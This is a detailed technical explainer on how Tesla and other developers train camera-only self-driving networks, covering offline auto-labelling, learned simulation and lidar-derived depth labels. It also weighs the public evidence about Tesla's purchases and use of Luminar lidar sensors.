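In the data centre, neural networks first sort the pixels into classes such as road and vehicle, estimate depth, and match points between images. Other software then looks for the 3D scene that best fits all the images together.

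For the road surface, Tesla trained a small network on each scene. Given a position on the ground, (x, y), it returns a height, z, and a class, c, such as lane line or kerb. The software projects the point (x, y, z) into each image and compares c with the class that the image networks found at that pixel. In simplified form, it adjusts the small network to minimise

E = Σ D(c, s)

where s is the class found in the image, D is a penalty for a mismatch, and the sum runs over all the points, cameras and frames. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a height error of 10 centimetres moves a point 10 metres away by about 10 pixels. A lane line at the wrong height would therefore miss its image in frame after frame, and E would be large.

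Using the whole clip largely avoids the problem that distance error grows with the square of the distance, but only for objects that stay still. A kerb 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 90 km/h will be 5 metres ahead three seconds later. The software can measure it from there, then use the car's recorded movement to work out how far away it was in the earlier frame. If the software has tracked that movement accurately, the label for the distant kerb is almost as precise as the close-up measurement.

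Tesla can also combine clips from several cars. One reconstruction shown in 2021 used 16 trips through the same place, aligned by their lane lines and road edges. Elluswamy said in his 2023 conference talk that Tesla was doing this with millions of clips. Without human input, additional offline networks then converted the reconstructed lanes into lines and labelled the traffic lights, including their colour and whether they applied to the car. Tesla uses these reconstructions to label clips and does not maintain them as maps for driving.

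Neural radiance fields are networks that learn a single scene well enough to draw it from new viewpoints. Elluswamy warned that their pictures may be sharp even when the underlying geometry is "fuzzy and cloudy". Tesla combined the technique with more conventional 3D reconstruction to get more clearly defined surfaces.

### A car hidden behind a lorry

For moving objects, the offline system's main advantage is that it can use later frames from the clip. Suppose a car in another lane is travelling at 15 metres a second when a lorry hides it for two seconds. The car brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared while hidden, and reappears 26 metres further on, travelling at 11 metres a second.

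A network in the Tesla has only the frames recorded so far. If it assumes that the hidden car has kept its speed, its estimate is 1 metre too far forward after one second and 4 metres after two. The offline system also has the frames in which the car reappears. It can match the two tracks and fit a smooth path between them. If p₀ and v₀ are the position and speed at the start of the gap, p₁ and v₁ are those at the end, and T is its length, a standard curve (a cubic) puts the car halfway through the gap at

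(p₀ + p₁)/2 + T(v₀ − v₁)/8 = 13 + 1 = 14 metres

The car really was 14 metres along at that moment. In practice, the positions at either end would also have some error. The label is also an inference, so if the car had swerved round a pothole and straightened up again while out of sight, the fitted path would not include the swerve.

Hindsight also improves speed estimates. Comparing an object's positions one second before and one second after a given moment avoids the delay of a live estimate. If each position is independently off by a metre, the speed error is about 0.7 metres a second.

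The live network then trains on the 14-metre label, although its input is only the video up to that point. It still can't see through the lorry, but it can learn that hidden cars continue to exist, and that a car whose brake lights came on just before it vanished will probably be further back than its earlier speed suggests. Where the video gives no clue, the network can only learn to make a sensible guess.

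Elluswamy, Bauch and colleagues (2021) patented the general method for Tesla in *Generating Ground Truth for Machine Learning from Time Series Elements*, with Karpathy among the inventors. In a later Tesla filing with the same title, the ground truth for one moment is "based on a plurality of time series elements", meaning several moments in the recording. Motional, another self-driving developer, also uses the method and gives the example of a pedestrian hidden by a tree, whom its offline system can locate from earlier and later sightings. Motional says auto-labelling cut the time it needs to annotate new data from weeks to hours.

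The offline system also has far more computing power and time. A car's computer has to finish its calculations within a few hundredths of a second. Karpathy pointed out in a 2022 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy*, that a data centre can process a one-minute clip for as long as needed, using networks too large to run in the car. The car's smaller network then learns to reproduce the result. This is a form of distillation, which means training one network (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher).

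### What people do, and the 2021 dataset

Karpathy split the labeling between people and computers because people can easily identify what is in a picture but are poor at tracking a car through three dimensions over time. People marked exactly which pixels belonged to a car or a pedestrian, and computers did the triangulation and reconstruction. People also checked and cleaned up the finished labels, though TechTalks noted that Karpathy did not say how much checking and cleanup was needed.

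The best-documented product of this system is the dataset Tesla built in 2021 to replace radar. It held one million ten-second videos, or about 2,800 hours of driving, and took up 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes). The videos had six billion object labels, an average of 6,000 per video, each with a box, a depth and a velocity. Tesla's current training data is certainly different.

One of the harder cases was snow falling off a lorry ahead, which made the early camera network lose track of the lorry. Tesla collected similar clips from its fleet, and the auto-labelling system processed 10,000 of them within a week, work that Elluswamy said would have taken people several months. In the clips Tesla showed, the retrained network kept track of the vehicle through the snow. Elluswamy's team repeated the process for about 200 conditions.

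Engineers still used radar offline to check the labels, and disagreements between radar and the cameras served as triggers. The network that allowed Tesla to remove radar had therefore learned partly from labels checked against radar. Cars built without radar could no longer provide that check.

### Retraining and shadow mode

After retraining the network, Tesla installed the new version in customers' cars in shadow mode, in which it processed live video but did not control the car. Software compared its output with the output of the network already in use, the radar readings and the driver's actions. *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru* (Yoney, 2021) describes this as a "shadow" program running in the background.

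If the new network detected a clear road but the driver braked hard, for example, the clip was worth examining. Engineers used such mistakes to refine the triggers and collect similar clips. They also turned the mistakes into tests for later versions, according to Dynamically Typed. The 2021 dataset went through seven rounds of this process.

Shadow mode suits a perception network because the positions of other cars do not depend on the network's output. It is less suited to a network that steers, because the car never carries out the shadow network's commands, so no one can observe what would have happened if it had.

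### Drivers' actions as labels

An end-to-end network outputs steering and acceleration, and every recording of a person driving already contains both. In imitation learning, the video is the input and the driver's next action is the label, so nobody has to reconstruct the scene or draw boxes around objects. In Palo Alto in 2023, Musk demonstrated driving decisions learned this way, without hand-written code for going around obstacles, Gulf News reported.

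When labels are easy to produce, the choice of clips matters more, because a network trained on random driving would mostly learn to follow a motorway lane. Tesla kept its data loop even after it stopped relying on the labels the loop was built to produce. Elluswamy said in 2025 that the company still uses written triggers and small networks to find rare events, and constantly compares the model's predictions with what actually happened.

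A well-known weakness of imitation is that small steering errors build up on the road but not on recordings, which helps explain why good results on recordings may not carry over to the road. Suppose a network steers the car half a degree off course at 90 km/h. On a recording this hardly matters, because the next frame again shows the road from where the human drove. On the road, the car drifts about 22 centimetres every second and is nearly a metre off course after four seconds. People usually correct their steering well before then, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from that position.

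Training can also use a reward. In February 2026, Elluswamy described the correct action as the one the human took or the one that "optimized the reward". With a reward, the network can learn from its own mistakes and potentially drive better than the people it copied, but it has to make those mistakes off public roads.

Explicit 3D labels are still useful because they can cover every vehicle and kerb in view, while a driver's action provides only a couple of numbers for each moment. Tesla also needs something to compare the network's extra 3D outputs with during training, though some of that comparison requires no labels. In 2022, Elluswamy described holding back some camera images, using the network's 3D output to draw what those images should contain, and correcting the network where the drawing differed from the real image. Tesla used this method in addition to its auto-labels.

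### Learned simulation

Tesla's 2021 simulator resembled a video game. Artists and algorithms built the streets, and because the software placed every object, it could label each one with its exact position and speed. This helped with scenes that auto-labelling handled badly, such as a crossing with hundreds of pedestrians, where the system mixed up people's tracks and got their speeds wrong. By then, Tesla had trained the networks in its cars on about 300 million simulated images with almost half a billion labels.

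The newer simulator is itself a neural network. The driving network takes video and produces an action. The simulator takes past video and an action and produces the next frames from all eight cameras. Elluswamy explained in June 2026 that Tesla can train both on the same recordings. The simulator doesn't need examples of good driving, because bad driving also shows how the view changes when someone turns the wheel.

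Connecting the two networks creates a closed loop. The driving network chooses an action, the simulator generates what the cameras would record next, and the driving network responds. The half-degree steering error now changes the video that follows. Engineers can add a penalty for collisions, using either another model or an explicit check for contact, and train the driving network on the outcome.

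Tesla also uses the simulator to replay old failures. In one real drive, the car passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Elluswamy showed a newer network giving the pedestrian and dog more room in a generated version of the scene. Engineers can also alter a scene, for instance by making a car that had stayed in its lane cut in front.

The simulator's pictures are detailed and consistent from camera to camera for a minute or more, but it does make mistakes. In February 2026, Elluswamy pointed out that the replay with the dog left out a stop sign from the original street. He said the sign was not the important detail, which is fair for a test of how much room the car gives a pedestrian, but the omission would ruin a test of whether the car stops at the sign. In his talks, Elluswamy shows that the simulator is useful but does not report how often its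 results match those of real drives, so the talks don't establish how far Tesla can rely on it to approve a new version.

Researchers elsewhere are doing similar work. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained driving networks in two kinds of simulator built from real driving data. One reprojected recorded images to new viewpoints, and the other used a learned world model. *World Modeling for Physical AI*, by kashyap7x, describes World Engine, a system that first imitates expert drivers and then practises on generated near-misses. It drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a manual intervention. That is evidence that the training carries over to real streets, though the distance is far too short to measure the rate of serious crashes.

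### Errors that more video cannot correct

An offline system can correct a mistake only if another frame, camera or trip contains better evidence, so it can't correct a fault they all share. Elluswamy acknowledged in his 2022 talk that sun glare, raindrops and dirt on the windscreen can badly distort camera-based reconstructions. His remedy was to compare descriptions of what each patch of the image depicts as well as the patch's raw colours, because glare changes the descriptions less easily. This helps when the camera has captured an object poorly, but not when it has missed the object entirely.

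When a car's headlights reach a pedestrian in dark clothes beside an unlit road, the offline system can go back and correctly label the frames from the previous two seconds. If the car turns onto another road before its headlights reach the pedestrian, the pedestrian may not be distinguishable in any frame, in which case the system will label the road as empty. As with any wrong label, neither training nor a test against the same labels would reveal the mistake.

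Errors of scale can also go unnoticed. Doubling both an object's distance ahead and its distance to the side leaves it in the same place in the image. The images from one moving camera could therefore show either a large scene crossed quickly or a small scene crossed slowly. Tesla can set the scale from the car's odometry, GPS and the known spacing of its cameras. But if that scale is off by 2 percent, every distance is too, and the reconstruction still matches the video almost perfectly.

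The triggers have the same weakness because they often depend on a disagreement. If the old and new networks both miss an object, comparing them won't reveal it. In 2021 the radar might still have detected it. In a car without radar, the remaining clue is the driver, who may brake or swerve, but that doesn't show how far away the object is. A robotaxi with nobody at the controls has no driver reaction to record.

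Karpathy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he saw no big open problems in creating these datasets. That is reasonable given his team's goal of producing accurate labels in huge numbers. But finding errors that every camera shares requires a measurement from something other than a camera, such as a lidar on the recording car.

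## How lidar measurements train and test a camera network

Tesla has not published how it trains camera networks with lidar. The closest description is in a Tesla patent, *Estimating object properties using visual image data* (2021), by James Anthony Musk (not Tesla's chief executive), Sahai and Elluswamy. In the patent, a training car carries radar, lidar or another sensor that measures distance. Software matches the measurements to objects in the camera images, and a network trained on the results is then used in cars that need only cameras. The patent's main example uses radar, and a company may patent methods it doesn't use. The method below therefore comes from research published by others, mainly NVIDIA's detailed account in *Foundation4D* (2026).

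### From laser points to labelled pixels

The recording car should have the same cameras as the production car, in the same places. An object's apparent size depends on the lens as well as the distance, so a network trained on images from one lens may misjudge distances in images from another. NVIDIA's recording cars have six cameras that take 30 images a second and a 128-beam lidar that completes ten scans a second.

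Engineers then calibrate the sensors. For each camera they need K, a small table of numbers that holds the focal length and the position of the image centre. They also need the rotation R and the shift t that convert a position measured from the lidar into one measured from the camera. A laser point at position X then appears in the image at

p = K(RX + t)

*BEVDepth* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022), an influential paper on camera-based detection, uses this equation to make its labels. Suppose that, after the rotation and shift, a point lies 2 metres to the right of the camera, 1 metre below it and 40 metres ahead. The focal length is 1,000 pixels, and the image centre is at column 640 and row 480. Multiplying by K gives 27,600, 20,200 and 40. Dividing the first two numbers by the third puts the point at column 690 and row 505. The label for that pixel is 40 metres. The software discards points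 that fall outside the image. Wide-angle lenses bend the picture, so they need a more complicated version of K.

Even a small error in R can give pixels the wrong distance. If the lidar and camera are misaligned by 0.1 degrees, a point 50 metres away shifts by about 9 centimetres, or nearly 2 pixels in this image. That shift is harmless in the middle of a wall, but a pedestrian half a metre wide covers only 10 pixels at that distance, so some of the pedestrian's pixels get the distance of the background and some background pixels get the pedestrian's. In *DrivingVoxels* (2026), a method for reconstructing street scenes, lidar depth improved the geometry more than any other training signal but made the rendered images slightly worse, which the paper attributes to misalignment between the lidar and the cameras.

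Timing errors can be larger. At 20 metres a second, a 50-millisecond difference between the two sensors' clocks puts every stationary object 1 metre out of place. Even if the clocks agree perfectly, the car moves 2 metres during one lidar scan, which takes a tenth of a second. NVIDIA's software therefore corrects each laser point for the car's movement at the instant of measurement. It also allows for the camera's rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. These corrections don't account for an oncoming lorry's own movement, which the software has to estimate separately.

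The sensors are also mounted in different places. A lidar on the roof may measure a wall over the top of a parked van, while the van hides the wall from a camera lower down. The equation would then assign the wall's distance to the van's pixels. To prevent this, the software compares points that land close together in the image and drops those that lie behind a nearer surface.

### Filling the gaps between laser points

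A single lidar scan labels few of the pixels in a camera image. If 128 beams cover 40 degrees from top to bottom, they are about 0.3 degrees apart, which leaves 5-pixel gaps between the rows of points in the image above. Engineers fill the gaps by combining scans taken as the car moves.

Buildings and road surfaces stay still, so NVIDIA's software combines their lidar points from the whole clip. Doing the same for a moving car would smear its points along the road, so the software tracks a 3D box around each moving object. It collects the points inside the box from up to ten scans, about a second's worth, and moves them to where the box was when the camera took the picture. If an image shows a moving object but no usable lidar points fall on it, the software leaves those pixels unlabelled, because the background's distance would be wrong for that object.

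The same points can produce labels for an occupancy network. A voxel that contains points is filled, and the voxels a pulse crossed on its way there are empty. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) describes UnO, a system that learns occupancy from this rule without human labels. Voxels that no pulse reached are unknown, and training has to leave them out.

An occupancy network scores much higher when its training leaves out what the sensors could not observe. *ShelfOcc* (Boeder, Gigengack and colleagues, 2025) trained the same network with and without restricting the training to voxels visible from the cameras. The network scored 56.1 percent with the restriction and 26.2 percent without it. The score is intersection over union, the number of voxels filled in both the prediction and the truth divided by the number filled in either.

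Combining scans introduces tracking and alignment errors, so some researchers use one scan at a time. The network can then learn the lidar's scanning pattern along with the shape of the street. *JustDepth* (2026), which estimates depth from a camera and radar, describes stripes in the output that follow the lidar's scan lines. Its remedies include adding points halfway between the lines and rotating the training images so that the lines do not always run the same way. *DrivingDepth* (2026) found a horizontal line in its depth maps at the edge of the lidar's coverage when training put too little weight on the direction surfaces face.

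### The training loss

Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how far the network's distances are from the labels. A common choice is the scale-invariant logarithmic loss from *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (2014):

L = (1/n) Σ dᵢ² − (λ/n²)(Σ dᵢ)², where dᵢ = log yᵢ − log yᵢ*

Here n is the number of labelled pixels, yᵢ is the network's distance for pixel i and yᵢ* is the measured distance. The difference between the logarithms of two distances depends only on their ratio. Estimating 40 metres for a van at 32 metres therefore adds as much to the loss as estimating 100 metres for a lorry at 80, because both estimates are 25 percent too high. If the loss used squared errors in metres, the lorry would count about six times as much as the van, and distant objects would dominate the training.

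The first term is the average squared error. The second reduces the loss when the errors all go the same way, by an amount that depends on λ, a number from 0 to 1. If every pixel is 25 percent too far, each dᵢ is 0.22 and the first term is 0.05. With λ at 1, the second term cancels the first, so the loss is zero even though the whole scene is at the wrong scale. With λ at 0.5, the value used in the 2014 paper, the loss is 0.025. If half the pixels are 25 percent too far and the other half 20 percent too near, the dᵢ add up to zero and the loss is 0.05 whatever the value of λ. Setting λ to 0.5 therefore penalises a distorted scene twice as heavily as a similar error in scale. A car needs the right scale to brake in time, so λ has to be below 1.

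The exact loss formula used in training may matter less than the labels. Li and colleagues divided distances into bands and trained their network to choose the right band. When they switched to a loss based on the plain error in distance, the network's detection score changed by only 0.1 points.

The trained network takes only images as input, so it can run unchanged on a car without lidar. The method also doesn't need people to draw labels. *Visual Implicit Geometry Transformer for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains an occupancy network directly on synchronised images and lidar recordings, without extra annotation.

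### Four uses for the same recordings

Engineers can use lidar measurements directly as labels. NVIDIA's *To Go the Distance, We Built Systems That Could Better Perceive It* describes a simple example, a network that estimates the distance to objects from one front camera. The company trained it on radar and lidar measurements to avoid assuming that the road was flat.

In distillation from lidar, the teacher network takes lidar data as input and the student takes only images. The student in *KD360-VoxelBEV* (2025) uses images from a single 360-degree camera. Both networks arrange their features on a map seen from above, so training can push the student's features towards the teacher's as well as correcting its final outputs. The teacher can supply a target for every part of the map, including the gaps between laser points, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

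The measurements can also improve an auto-labeller, which engineers train on data from the few cars with lidar and then run on video from customers' cars. *Foundation4D* would suit this work better than driving because it needs almost 10 seconds on a data-centre chip to process 24 sets of images from six cameras, and it can use later frames to correct earlier ones. NVIDIA already uses its output to help reconstruct scenes for simulation without lidar data. A small number of lidar cars could therefore benefit a whole fleet, provided that the fleet's cameras and streets resemble those in the training data.

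Finally, lidar can test a camera network on drives kept out of its training. Engineers have to hold back whole drives because neighbouring frames are so alike that a network could do well on one frame just because it trained on the next. This test can find scale errors that cameras alone would miss. For example, if a camera-based reconstruction is 2 percent too large, an object it labels as 51 metres away will be 50 metres away when measured by lidar.

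Whether a test would catch such a fault depends on how the error is measured. On 1,253 test clips, *Foundation4D* had an average depth error of 8 percent of the true distance. Before measuring this error, the test multiplied all the estimated distances in a clip by one factor, chosen to line up the estimated camera path with the true one. This allows a fair comparison of the shape of reconstructions, but it removes most of any error in overall scale. A carmaker checking whether its cars brake at the right moment would have to test the unscaled distances.

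An average also obscures how much accuracy falls with distance. For five common classes of road user, the same network's detection score was 52 percent within 64 metres and 11 percent between 108 and 200 metres. Its occupancy output had an IoU for people of 8.3 percent in the first 50 metres ahead and 0.8 percent in the next 50. The network still had difficulty judging distant objects from images after training on about 695 hours of driving with lidar labels.

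### How much lidar labels help

Li and colleagues began with a camera network that had learned depth only indirectly, from labelled 3D boxes. On the nuScenes dataset, its depth estimates for objects were off by an average of three times the true distance, yet it reached a mean average precision of 28.2 percent. Replacing its depth estimates with fixed random values lowered that score by only 3.7 points. The network had spread each object over many possible distances, and a later stage picked out a usable one.

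Adding lidar depth labels during training cut the network's average depth error from 303 percent to 23 percent, but raised its detection score only from 28.2 to 30.4. Replacing the network's own depth estimates with lidar depth at run time raised the score to 47.0. In this experiment, training with lidar gave about an eighth of the improvement gained by using lidar depth at run time.

That experiment used a small network, low-resolution images and one moment at a time, so its figures are weak evidence of the gap in 2026. On the same validation drives, *Foundation4D* reached 60.9 percent with cameras alone, well above the 2022 network's score with true depth, although it also used frames recorded after the moment being analyzed. NVIDIA repeated part of the older comparison on its own data. A network trained only to detect objects scored 40.9 percent, and training it on depth and occupancy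 too raised the score to 42.1. The starting network had already learned about 3D geometry elsewhere, which may have made the gain smaller.

In both experiments, the networks already learned from 3D boxes, which include distance. Adding lidar depth raised their scores by a point or two. Lidar makes a much larger difference when the alternative is to make all the 3D labels from images.

Boeder and colleagues built such labels for nuScenes by running existing image networks over whole clips, combining the stationary parts and adding moving objects frame by frame. They trained three published occupancy networks on these labels. The table compares their scores with those of the same designs trained on lidar-derived labels. The score is mIoU, the IoU averaged over classes such as cars, pavements and pedestrians.

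| Network | Lidar-derived labels | Camera-derived labels |
|---|---|---|
| CVT-Occ | 42.4% | 19.2% |
| COTR | 46.4% | 18.7% |
| STCOcc | 46.8% | 22.9% |

The lidar-trained networks score about twice as high, partly because their labels also included human annotations of what each object was. Scoring only whether each voxel is filled, regardless of class, narrows the gap for COTR to 75.0 against 53.7 percent. The test also favours lidar, because its ground truth comes from the same lidar recordings and the same process as the lidar training labels. The voxels are 40 centimetres wide, so a wall 20 metres away that is placed 3 percent too far can land in the wrong voxels. The camera-derived labels were not completely independent of 3D sensors either, because the image network that produced them had learned geometry from other datasets with 3D measurements.

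Camera-only labelling has improved slowly on this benchmark since then. In *LetOccVote*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) checked each estimated depth against neighbouring frames, refining it if enough frames agreed and discarding it if enough contradicted it and none agreed. Their best network reached 23.1 percent on the same classes, ten months after Boeder and colleagues reached 22.9. Its geometric IoU was 53.3, slightly lower than the earlier 56.1.

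Evidence from another dataset is more favorable to cameras. *GS-Occ3D* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed all of Waymo's public driving dataset from its images, then used the reconstruction to make occupancy labels, which mark where space is filled but not what fills it. Networks trained on these labels did slightly worse on Waymo's drives than networks trained on lidar labels, but better on nuScenes, a dataset neither group had trained on. One plausible reason is that a network trained on lidar labels learns some patterns specific to that lidar, such as where its coverage stops, which help only on tests made with the same sensor.

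These results support using lidar in training, but they do not show how much Tesla would gain. The camera labels in the nuScenes experiments came from 20-second clips. Tesla has described labelling clips of up to a minute and combining many trips through the same place, which should make the geometry from cameras more accurate and leave fewer errors for lidar to correct.

### What lidar labels cannot do

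At run time the network has only the image, however good its training labels were. Suppose two equally common situations produce identical images, but an object is 50 metres away in one and 70 in the other. With λ at 0, the logarithmic loss is lowest at the geometric mean, 59 metres, which is wrong in both situations. With more labels, the network would give that answer more reliably. A network that outputs probabilities could report both distances, which is more useful to a planner, but it still could not determine which was correct.

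The same limit applies when the camera fails to record a pedestrian on a dark road. A lidar can measure the pedestrian and label the frame correctly, but if the pixels are no different from those of an empty road, the network can learn only how often such roads have someone on them. Training on these frames might even make it brake for pedestrians who are not there. If the pixels contain a faint trace of the pedestrian, lidar labels are valuable because they can train the network to use evidence that a human labeller would miss.

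Another difficulty is that a small fleet of lidar cars seldom records rare scenes. Ten cars that together drive 2,000 kilometres a day would meet a situation that occurs once in a million kilometres about once every 500 days. An auto-labeller trained on their recordings can label rare scenes from customers' cars, but those scenes are the least like its training data, and the customers' cars have no lidar to check the labels against. Camera-only methods can use far more of the available video. *MonoSOWA* (2025), for example, labels cars in 3D from a single moving camera, without lidar or human annotation, and can combine recordings from different camera setups.

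Lidar also makes mistakes. A pulse may pass through a window and return from the room behind it, or bounce off a shiny surface and never come back. The 2014 depth paper notes that measured depth is often missing around windows, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects. Its loss skips those pixels, which avoids training on false distances but leaves the network without correction there. Occupancy labels can fail more seriously. They mark the path of each pulse as empty, so if a pulse crosses a glass door, the door is labeled as free space.

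Raindrops and spray can reflect a pulse early, putting points in empty air. NVIDIA's software removes stationary points with too few neighbours, which should catch many of these. However, such a filter can also remove a thin pole or wire. Dark surfaces reflect little light. The returning signal weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a car that reflects a tenth as much light as another disappears from the lidar at about a third of the distance. A distant black car may therefore get few labels or none.

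These faults affect tests as well as training. Zhang and colleagues show a scene in which their camera network fills in part of the street that the lidar-derived ground truth leaves incomplete. A benchmark that counts such a gap as empty space marks the correct prediction as an error. When a camera network and a lidar disagree, engineers therefore still have to look at the recording to find out which is wrong.

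## What is known of Tesla's own use of lidar

Tesla has bought lidar sensors and driven test cars that carry them. There is good evidence for both, but much less for what Tesla does with the recordings, because the company has said very little about it. The evidence consists of documents such as patents and financial filings, first-hand statements, sightings of the cars on the street, and inferences that journalists and analysts have drawn from these.

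### From the patent to the Florida photograph

The oldest document is a patent by James Anthony Musk and colleagues on training camera networks with distance sensors. Tesla filed the original application on 19 February 2019, two months before Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" at Autonomy Day.

Tesla was still pursuing the idea in 2026. A European patent application by Musk and colleagues, published on 13 May, claims a method that uses readings from a distance sensor as "ground-truth distance labels" for a series of images. Neither document shows that Tesla has trained a network on lidar data. Both also cover radar, which Tesla's customer cars still had in 2019.

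People have seen Teslas with lidar since at least 2020, when a Model Y was photographed in the San Francisco Bay Area with what looked like several of Luminar's Hydra sensors on its roof. Teslarati noted that Luminar, an American lidar maker, sold the Hydra for testing and development. Commenters guessed that Tesla was using the sensors to check its self-driving software, and InsideEVs repeated the guess.

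On 20 May 2021, Grayson Brulte, a consultant to the self-driving industry, photographed a similar Model Y in Palm Beach, Florida. This sighting is stronger evidence because Bloomberg followed it up, in a report that Transport Topics reprinted as *Tesla Tests Lidar, Which Musk Once Scorned*. California's vehicle registry confirmed that the car's manufacturer plate belonged to Tesla. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Luminar had sold Tesla the sensors under a contract for testing and development, but they did not know how Tesla planned to use them. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, thought Tesla was probably validating its camera system, since switching to lidar would leave a million cars already sold without the hardware they needed.

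One piece of evidence from that period points to labelling instead. Unofficial notes posted on HackMD, from a Tesla vision talk apparently given by Karpathy in 2021, mention combining radar, lidar and camera data to make labels offline. If the notes are accurate, Tesla was at least considering lidar as a source of labels. They describe what "can be applied", so they don't show that Tesla routinely did this.

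### Luminar's disclosure and Musk's reply

In a letter to shareholders on 7 May 2024, Luminar said that Tesla had been "our largest lidar customer in Q1" and had accounted for more than 10 percent of its $21.0 million revenue, as Bloomberg (2024) reported. Luminar filed the letter with the US securities regulator the same day, according to the SEC's file listing (2024). This is the best evidence that Tesla bought lidar, because a listed company faces legal penalties for misleading its investors.

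In Luminar's *LAZR Q1 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), chief financial officer Tom Fennimore explained that the company names any customer that provides over 10 percent of a quarter's revenue. Tesla had ordered before, but its orders were "more lumpy than recurring". That pattern suits a company equipping a batch of test cars, since fitting lidar to production cars would require steady deliveries.

Fennimore also said Luminar could "only speculate" about what Tesla was doing with the sensors. Luminar's chief executive, Austin Russell, then added that Tesla had made the company sign a non-disclosure agreement, so Luminar may have known more than it said.

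Musk replied on X the next day, "We don't need them even for that anymore." Teslarati (2024) took "that" to mean collecting ground truth data. According to *Tesla Is Anti-Lidar. So Why Is It This Lidar Company's Biggest Customer?* (Stumpf, 2024), Musk was answering a fan account, Whole Mars Catalog, and meant validation. On either reading, "anymore" implies that Tesla once needed lidar for that purpose. The reply is the closest Tesla's current management has come to confirming such use.

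The reply does not explain why Tesla had spent over $2 million on lidar in a quarter that had ended only five weeks earlier. Tesla may have placed the order before its engineers decided they could do without the sensors. Musk may have been exaggerating, or may have meant that lidar was still useful but no longer essential.

### How many sensors Tesla bought

Stumpf estimated that Tesla had bought about 2,100 sensors by dividing 10 percent of Luminar's revenue by a price of $1,000 per sensor. The 2021 Model Y had four sensors, so 2,100 would equip about 525 cars. Stumpf thought that was a lot for validation, and mentioned speculation that the sensors were for the Cybercab, robotaxis in China or Tesla's humanoid robot.

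The price is the weak point in this estimate. Luminar had only just started series production, for Volvo, and Russell said on the call that the quarter included no revenue from it. Fennimore warned that the average selling price would drop as soon as Luminar was shipping Volvo series-production sensors instead of prototypes. Tesla therefore probably paid the higher prototype price. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumed price, using $2.1 million of revenue.

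| Assumed price per sensor | Sensors | Cars, at four each |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2,100 | 525 |
| $5,000 | 420 | 105 |
| $10,000 | 210 | about 50 |
| $20,000 | 105 | about 25 |

Other unknowns could raise or lower the figures. Tesla's share of the revenue exceeded 10 percent by an undisclosed amount, which would raise the count, while any money spent on software or engineering support would lower it. Tesla may also have bought spares, or fitted a different number of sensors to each car.

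A fleet of several dozen or a few hundred cars would fit Luminar's disclosure as well as Stumpf's 525 does. Russell said the fleets that carmakers then used to collect lidar data were very small, usually in the hundreds. The purchase can therefore be explained without a secret lidar product. Optics and Photonics News' *Eventful Times for Luminar Technologies* (2024) also suggested that the purchase was less significant than it seemed, and attributed it to testing and validation. TimesLIVE's *Luminar says Tesla is biggest customer for its lidar sensors* (2024) made a narrower claim, reporting only that Teslas on sale had no lidar and that it was not clear where the company used the sensors.

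### Lidar cars after Musk's reply

Tesla kept driving cars with lidar after Musk's post. Klender (2024), in *Tesla Model X testing mule spotted with LiDAR rig*, reported that a Model X engineering car with a lidar rig appeared in Northern California in the run-up to the Cybercab's unveiling on 10 October 2024. Klender thought the rig was the same type as those photographed in 2020 and 2021. If so, the car is evidence that Tesla was still using lidar, but not evidence about the sensors it bought in 2024.

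In *The Road to Autonomous Intelligence with Andrej Karpathy*, a No Priors podcast episode released on 5 September 2024, Karpathy is usually reported as saying that Tesla uses expensive sensors during training. By this account, some of its cars drive around with lidar and also do mapping, and Tesla distils the results into the camera-only package that it puts in customers' cars. Karpathy had led this work, but he left Tesla in 2022, so his account is first-hand only for the years before that. It is compatible with Musk's claim that Tesla had since stopped needing lidar.

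In May 2025, a month before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, people photographed at least two Model Ys there with equipment on their roofs, according to Tesla Oracle's *Multiple Tesla Model Ys with Robotaxi validation equipment spotted in Austin* (2025). The rigs differed, and the site identified only the older model's as likely lidar. The older car also had what looked like extra cameras on its front bumper, where only the newer Model Y normally has one. Tesla Oracle suggested that Tesla was preparing older cars to carry passengers. Tesla may instead have wanted the older car's recordings to match the newer car's camera views, which would make them more useful for training or testing its software.

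Tesla Oracle's *Tesla is mapping Austin, Texas for Robotaxi service and Cybertruck FSD* describes sightings, after the launch, of Model Ys and Cybertrucks with similar equipment driving back and forth across Austin's South Congress Bridge. Lidar-equipped Model Ys later appeared in Plano, near Dallas. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Robotaxi Testing Expands* (2025) mentions earlier sightings in Phoenix, after which Arizona approved testing there.

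Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi heads to a new major Texas city* called lidar-equipped Teslas a telltale sign that a robotaxi service is coming. Tesla's robotaxis did reach Dallas, but the sightings can't show how reliable the sign is. Enthusiasts look hardest for these cars where they expect a launch, and sightings in cities that never get the service are soon forgotten.

Tesla's purchases from Luminar are harder to trace after 2024. On 26 November 2025, 18 months after Musk's reply, Bloomberg Law's *Volvo, Tesla Supplier Luminar Gears Up for Debt Restructuring* (2025) reported that Luminar "also supplies Tesla Inc." The present tense suggests a continuing relationship, but the reporter could have been referring to the earlier orders.

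Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection on 15 December 2025, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Quantum Computing Inc to Buy Luminar Subsidiary*. MicroVision, another lidar maker, bought Luminar's lidar business at auction for $33 million, WardsAuto reported, and the sale closed in early February 2026, according to Luminar's law firm, Weil. MicroVision also acquired "certain commercial contracts and orders", according to Chowdhry (2026), *MicroVision To Acquire Luminar Lidar Assets For $33 Million*. It is not clear whether any were with Tesla. MicroVision's chief executive planned to approach Volvo as a customer, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Microvision Aquires Luminar, Plans Relationship Restoration, Multi-industry Push*. Luminar's collapse would not have stopped Tesla from using the sensors it already owned or buying from another supplier.

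### Labelling, validation or mapping

Besides labelling and validation, engineers can use lidar recordings to build a street map for other cars to use while driving. The recording car looks the same in each case, and one set of recordings could serve all three purposes.

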